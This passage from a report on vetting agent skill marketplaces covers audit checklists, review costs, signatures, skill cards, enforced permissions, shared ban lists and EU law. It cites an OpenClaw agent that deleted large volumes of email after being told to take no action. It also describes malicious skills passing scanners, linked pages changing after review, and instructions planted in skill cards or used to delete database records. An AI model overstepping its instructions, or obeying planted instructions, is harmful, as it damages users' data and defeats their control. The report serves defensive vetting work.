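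Random audits by people are the only way to find what every automatic check misses. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen approved plugins and find nothing malicious, the true share of malicious plugins is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 reviews. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours, or about five hours a week for a year. An operator can get more from those hours by examining popular plugins and plugins from new accounts more often, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall share.

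### Whether secret rules help

Keeping a scanner secret slows evasion because each attempt reveals less. But the three scanners used by skills.sh are closed services, and they still passed Trail of Bits' test skills. Trail of Bits does say that having a scanner at hand as a fixed target made the test skill that took longest to develop much easier to refine, so openness also helps attackers.

Openness also lets outsiders find faults. Yang and colleagues could measure ClawHub's static rules only because OpenClaw publishes the code. Anyone can check the disagreement among ClawHub's scanners because OpenClaw released their results. A marketplace can publish what it prohibits, how its scanners work and how well they perform, but keep its test samples, reserve checks and choice of plugins to audit private. It should plan to replace these regularly, assuming that publishers will eventually work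 them out.

### An audit checklist

The thresholds below are starting points that an operator or buyer can adjust to its own risks.

| What to test | Result that counts as a fail |
|---|---|
| Labels in the test set | A scanner supplied any of the labels, or nobody can say who confirmed them |
| False alarms at the real base rate | Clearing them would take more hours than the reviewers have |
| Malicious plugins newer than the scanner | Recall is more than ten points lower than on older samples |
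| Each type of harm separately | The scanner catches less than half of any type, or the set has fewer than 20 examples of it |
| Harmless plugins that use credentials or install software | The system blocks any of them without a person's review |
| Packages with a file that the scanner cannot read | Any of them receives a clean verdict |
| Repeated revisions of a blocked plugin | One passes before a person has looked at the series |
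| Harmless imitations of malware, submitted by the operator's own staff as Alfred and Bob did at Workloft | One goes live, or staff cannot withdraw it the same day |
| Random audits of approved plugins | Nobody has done one in the past three months, or a malicious find led to no change in the checks |

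## What stronger vetting would require

A marketplace that fails such an audit can add scanners, hire reviewers or admit fewer publishers. It can also accept that some malicious plugins will get through and rely on agent developers to limit what any plugin can do. These choices differ in who pays, which attacks they stop and which honest publishers they turn away.

### Four ways to run a catalogue

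| Regime | Who pays | What it stops | What it lets through | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace with layered scanning | The marketplace, for scans; users and honest publishers, for mistakes | Known malware and behaviour that contradicts the description | Harm in linked pages or behind a believable explanation | Few people outright, though many get a warning |
| Curated catalogue with human review | The curator | Mass campaigns, since a person must accept each plugin | Well-disguised plugins, and linked content that changes after review | Newcomers and makers of niche tools |
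| Private catalogue | Each employer | Anything that nobody in the organisation has approved | Colleagues' mistakes and hasty approvals | Outside publishers, and users without an employer to do the checking |
| Open publication with strict limits | Agent developers, who build the enforcement, and users, who grant permissions | Any action beyond what the user allowed | Harm within the permissions the user granted | Tools that need broad access |

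ClawHub is the main example of an open marketplace with layered scanning, while NVIDIA's collection of verified skills is a curated catalogue that accepts only work from its own product teams. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes checks that go beyond security. NVIDIA compares each new skill with those already in the catalogue to avoid publishing the same capability twice. It also has agents attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill, and measures the difference. A skill that doesn't improve the results is not ready for release, however well it scores on security. An open marketplace could also compare new skills with existing ones to find clones, such as the Paperclip skills that were identical to the originals when they first appeared.

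Several companies already run private catalogues. At the payments company Block, engineers share hundreds of skills for work such as code review and outage response. At the marketing agency Brainlabs, any employee can submit a skill, and a person reviews it before colleagues' agents receive it. The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms* reports that administrators on Anthropic's business plans can manage skills centrally and push them to every user. At 15 minutes per skill, one reviewer could check a library of 300 in about 75 hours, which most large employers could spare.

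A private catalogue needs upkeep too. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) describes a developer who leaves a company while a skill they installed stays active with their credentials. It recommends keeping an inventory of each skill's version, fingerprint, installer and latest scan, and having a procedure for withdrawing skills when someone leaves.

### The case for openness

Openness lets people who know a job well teach agents how to do it. Jones argues in *Agent Skills* that a person who understands the work should have a direct way to explain it, and that a shared skill improves as colleagues find exceptions its author missed. Publishers listed a million skills on skills.sh in seven months, and users installed them nearly 280 million times.

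Jones is a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes the standard. Her examples come mostly from companies such as Block and Brainlabs, where colleagues know who wrote each skill, so they support sharing skills more than letting strangers publish them.

A stronger argument is that most plugins are harmless. In ClawHub's figures for May, there were more than 300 other skills for each one rated malicious. Many of those other skills have few downloads, and a curator with limited time would probably leave them out first. Hobbyists and users with unusual needs would lose most, because a large company can write its own skills. Openness also lets a newcomer become known without a brand, a legal identity on file or a friend among the curators.

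### What human review would cost

Five minutes is enough for a quick look at a suspicious skill, but a careful review takes longer. At 15 minutes each, ClawHub's 25,504 suspicious skills would take about 6,400 hours, or a little over three years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The median suspicious skill has a SKILL.md file of about 5,600 characters, according to Koc and colleagues, which takes around four minutes to read. That leaves only about 11 minutes to open any scripts, check where data goes and write down the reasons for the decision.

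The table extends the calculation to other workloads. It assumes that a reviewer costs $50 an hour, that ClawHub receives 3,000 submissions a day, and that the judge rates new submissions suspicious as often as it does existing skills.

| Workload | Plugins | Hours | Reviewer-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's suspicious skills on 31 May | 25,504 | 6,400 | 3.2 | $320,000 |
| ClawHub's whole catalogue | 67,453 | 16,900 | 8.4 | $840,000 |
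| A year of new suspicious submissions to ClawHub | 414,000 | 103,000 | 52 | $5.2 million |
| Every skill on skills.sh | 1 million | 250,000 | 125 | $12.5 million |

Reviewing the backlog would take far less time than keeping up with new submissions. Many submissions are updates, though, and reviewers can check these faster if they see only the changes. If four in five were updates that took three minutes each, ClawHub's yearly review time would fall to about 37,000 hours, or the work of 19 reviewers.

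Reviewing all of skills.sh would cost about 4.5 cents per install to date. That is cheap for the protection it might give, but installs are free, so a marketplace would need another source of money. A submission fee that covered 15 minutes of review would be $12.50. At that rate, the maintainers of the 163-skill science library would pay about $2,000 to list each skill separately, which could drive them away.

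An operator could start by reviewing the most downloaded tenth of ClawHub, which would take about 1,700 hours and cover nearly half of all downloads. Attackers can do harm before their skills become that popular, so reviewers would also need to look at new accounts and at plugins that handle money or passwords.

Human review does not guarantee a correct decision. Maintainers reviewed AIR's test skill and still accepted it into their collection, and the two people who read flagged skills for Etteib and colleagues disagreed on a third of them. Koc and colleagues suggest that reviewers record separate facts, such as a skill's purpose, its privileges and where it sends data, and base the verdict on them. Such a record would show what two reviewers disagree about and save time in reviewing the next version.

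### Curation or more layers

Trail of Bits argues that no amount of scanning or language-model analysis can reliably detect malicious content in skills, and that better scanners would help only "at the margins". It strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces for agents that work in sensitive settings. It recommends that organisations instead curate their own catalogues, pin versions, control who can add or update a plugin, and leave the decision to people.

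Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, agree that a marketplace should never base a decision on one scanner alone. They recommend combining tools that look for different things and having people settle disputed cases. They consider sandbox runs the most accurate evidence but costly at a marketplace's scale.

The two sides disagree about whether an open marketplace can combine enough imperfect checks to deserve users' trust. The low overlap among ClawHub's scanners does not settle the question, because it could mean either that each scanner catches a different kind of problem or that they flag skills almost at random. Only human labels can show which is true, and Koc and colleagues have not yet released theirs.

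If three vetting layers each catch 80 per cent of malicious plugins and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8 per cent of malicious plugins get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the layers share a blind spot, as many as 20 per cent do. The scanners that AIR named all examined only the submitted package, so another scanner of the same kind would not have caught AIR's test skill. False positives also accumulate. If each layer wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless plugins and these mistakes are unrelated, about 6 per cent of harmless plugins get at least one flag. An extra layer is therefore most useful when it examines something the others ignore, such as linked pages or network traffic.

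Each side has a stake in its answer. Trail of Bits maintains a curated collection, OpenClaw built ClawHub's language-model judge, and NVIDIA built SkillSpector. The two sides also address different readers. An employer can follow Trail of Bits' advice because it can refuse every plugin that its staff have not examined. A public marketplace can't do that and remain open, so it has to rely on layers of checks. Individual users whose agents hold valuable credentials should not rely on those checks alone.

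### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets users check that a plugin's files are the ones somebody approved. For the log-summarising skill, it would work as follows:

1. After the review, the signer's software computes a fingerprint of every file in the skill's folder.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints with a private key that only the signer holds.
3. The marketplace distributes the signature with the skill.
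4. The user's software recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the signed list.
5. It checks that the signature matches the signer's certificate, and that the certificate comes from a source the user trusts.

NVIDIA already signs skills in its own catalogue, though it describes this as a public experiment. It uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which covers a whole folder instead of a single file. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* advises strict checking for production releases, so that verification fails if someone has added a file since the signing. The example in NVIDIA's announcement tolerates added files, so users are safer following the stricter instructions.

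A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them, but not that they are safe. AIR's test skill would have passed a signature check because only the linked page changed. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the harmful version himself. A second signature from the marketplace would have helped only if the marketplace had reviewed each version and users' software had refused versions without that signature. Someone who steals a signing key can also produce valid signatures.

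The signature should cover the same files as the scan. NVIDIA's pipeline scans a selected part of each skill but signs the whole folder, so users might assume that a signed file has been scanned. The risk is small when a company signs only its own teams' work, but a marketplace that signs outside developers' plugins should scan everything it signs.

Build provenance is a signed record, produced by a build service, of the source repository, the exact revision and the resulting package. It lets anyone confirm that the package came from that source, but the package can still be unsafe, as the OpenAPI React Query Codegen attack showed. A skill made only of prose has nothing to build, so its provenance is the repository and revision the text came from.

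Knowing who wrote a skill can settle cases that scanning can't. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a helper script that would look very suspicious in a stranger's package, but was probably necessary in the environment Anthropic wrote it for. A marketplace that can confirm Anthropic as the author has a good reason to accept the script, but it should send the same code to a reviewer if it comes from an unknown publisher.

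OWASP also recommends transparency logs, public records of every publication, update and deletion that nobody can change without detection. If someone stole a publisher's account, the publisher could then notice a release they did not make.

### Skill cards

A skill card gives users information that a signature leaves out. NVIDIA's cards cover a skill's purpose, author, licence, dependencies, known limitations and risks. NVIDIA gives the example of a developer who is building an agent to schedule deliveries and considering its skill for cuOpt, a route-planning program. The card shows who wrote the skill, what it accesses besides cuOpt, and whether NVIDIA has tested the program on real routing problems.

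In NVIDIA's process, the author completes the card and reviewers check it. Software can draft all the required fields, but people still have to verify them. A card that nobody checks is only the publisher's description, and signing it prevents later changes but doesn't make it true. ClawHub fills in its cards itself. This is safer for facts it can observe, such as the files' origin, but it can't observe a publisher's intentions.

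Marketplaces could mark each entry as "checked by the marketplace" or "stated by the publisher". They should also scan the card's text, because NVIDIA's agents load the card alongside the skill, and a dishonest publisher could put instructions in it.

### Permissions that software enforces

Declaring permissions helps users decide, but it protects them only if software blocks everything else. The log-summarising skill could work like this:

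1. The publisher declares that the skill needs to read the log folder, and needs neither the network nor the command line.
2. The marketplace compares the declaration with the files and with a sandbox run.
3. The user sees the list and approves it before installation.
4. When the skill runs, the agent's software or the operating system blocks any other access.

If the skill's script tries to send the logs elsewhere, the fourth step blocks the transfer, even if the marketplace missed the script. Ordinary software has to do the blocking, because a language model may follow a persuasive instruction.

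OWASP recommends rejecting skills that lack a permission list, and listing each permitted web domain instead of just allowing or forbidding network access. It also advises extra review for any skill that wants to change the files that store an agent's identity and memory, since those changes can affect the agent after the user removes the skill. Each skill should have its own limited credentials instead of sharing the agent's.

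Access limits also reduce the damage from honest mistakes. OWASP cites the case of Summer Yue, a Meta AI researcher who asked OpenClaw to review an email inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted large volumes of email before someone stopped it. Read-only access would have prevented this.

Permissions are harder to enforce for skills than for phone apps. An agent reads a skill's instructions together with everything else in the conversation, so its software may be unable to identify which skill prompted an action. Running each skill in a separate process, as OWASP recommends, helps with scripts. For written instructions, the software could give the agent only the permissions that all the active skills share, but this would stop some harmless combinations of skills from working.

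A permission can also be too coarse. OWASP describes a skill that has permission to query a database, and a planted instruction makes it delete records. A read-only credential prevents this, but a skill that legitimately edits records would still be vulnerable.

Under strict limits, honest publishers would have to write new declarations for the many ClawHub skills whose permissions are missing or inaccurate. Users would face more requests and might start approving them without reading. An agent could reduce the number of requests by allowing harmless permissions automatically and asking only about credentials, money, deletion and outside addresses.

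### Shared lists of banned plugins and publishers

OWASP reports that the same accounts published malicious skills on both ClawHub and skills.sh, which did not share scanning results. A shared list of confirmed findings would let each marketplace protect its users from malicious skills found on the other.

Lists of files and web addresses are easier to share across marketplaces, and VirusTotal's records already serve this purpose. Banning publishers across marketplaces is riskier because the same username may belong to different people on different sites, and an honest developer may have lost control of an account. Marketplaces also have different rules. For example, ClawHub judged a browser-automation skill malicious, but another marketplace might allow it.

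A fair shared ban list would identify publishers by a permanent account number, give the reason and evidence for each ban, and set a date for reviewing it. Other marketplaces could block confirmed malware automatically but send other submissions from a listed publisher to a reviewer. If the publisher won an appeal, the marketplace that added the entry would have to correct it everywhere. Otherwise, one false positive could exclude a publisher from every catalogue.

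Most of these measures exist only in part:

| Measure | In use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | NVIDIA's own catalogue | Signing on ClawHub, as of 31 May; signatures on all skills, by OWASP |
| Build provenance | npm packages | A verified signing identity for every published skill, by OWASP |
| Transparency logs | Website certificates | Logs for skill marketplaces, by OWASP |
| Skill cards | NVIDIA and ClawHub | Wider use of NVIDIA's public template |
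| Enforced permissions | Optional sandboxes, such as OpenClaw's | A common permission list that every agent enforces, by OWASP |
| Shared ban lists | VirusTotal's records of files and addresses | Shared intelligence among marketplaces, by OWASP |

### Who sets the standards

OWASP's list is voluntary guidance. Version 0.5, from June 2026, rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, and excessive permissions, misleading metadata, unsafe reading of skill files and weak isolation as high. Poor scanning ranks lower, alongside unverified updates, lack of oversight and the loss of security information when skills move between platforms. For example, a skill that lists one permitted domain on its original platform may have unrestricted network access on the next. OWASP proposes a universal skill format to prevent this.

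On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the gift covers the name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, and anyone can contribute without joining the foundation.

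The transfer of Agent Skills to the Linux Foundation does not change who checks plugins. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap of versioned releases, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. Versioning matters for vetting because software can enforce a rule consistently only if everyone knows which version of it applies. KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that the specification had no version number at the time of the transfer. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, had called it "heavily under-specified", citing, for example, a field in which each agent developer can store whatever they like.

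A common permission list would therefore need a formal change to the standard, and more than 70 agent platforms would have to enforce it. Shared software could make enforcement easier. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) received OpenSandbox, a project for running agents safely that Alibaba contributed, on the same day as Agent Skills.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware products. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties follow on 11 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must report both severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Once they learn of a problem, they have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a full report. Severe incidents include the introduction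 of malicious code into a product, according to TechTarget.

Most hobby publishers have no such duty. The European Commission does not count free and open-source software as commercial if its makers earn nothing from it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the Commission adopted in July, which is not legally binding. A donation link does not make a project commercial, even if donations exceed costs, unless donating is in effect the price of access. The guidance gives the following likely results for agent plugins:

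| Who | Reporting duty |
|---|---|
| A person who gives away an open-source plugin | No |
| Anyone who sells a plugin that runs on the user's computer | Yes, as a manufacturer |
| A company that gives away a plugin to earn money from another product | Probably, as a manufacturer |
| An organisation that sustains free software intended for commercial use | Yes, as an "open-source steward", without fines |
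| The publisher of an MCP server that runs only on the publisher's machine | Usually not |

A skill that contains only prose is a harder case, because the Act covers software and hardware, and an instruction file may be neither.

Free marketplaces are probably outside the duty too. Prighter's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Recital 20* reproduces the passage on package managers and open repositories, under which hosting software does not by itself count as supplying it. A host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially, so a marketplace that sells plugins may have obligations that ClawHub does not. The duty to report incidents still falls on manufacturers and stewards, so a company that sells an agent could have to report an attack that came through a plugin if the attack compromised the agent itself.

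Companies that build other people's software into their products must check those components once the Act's main duties apply. The Act will affect these companies more than malicious publishers, who will still not report themselves. Under those duties, a company that ships skills from a public marketplace inside a commercial agent would need its own evidence that the skills are safe, because a "Pass" on ClawHub or a valid signature would not provide it.
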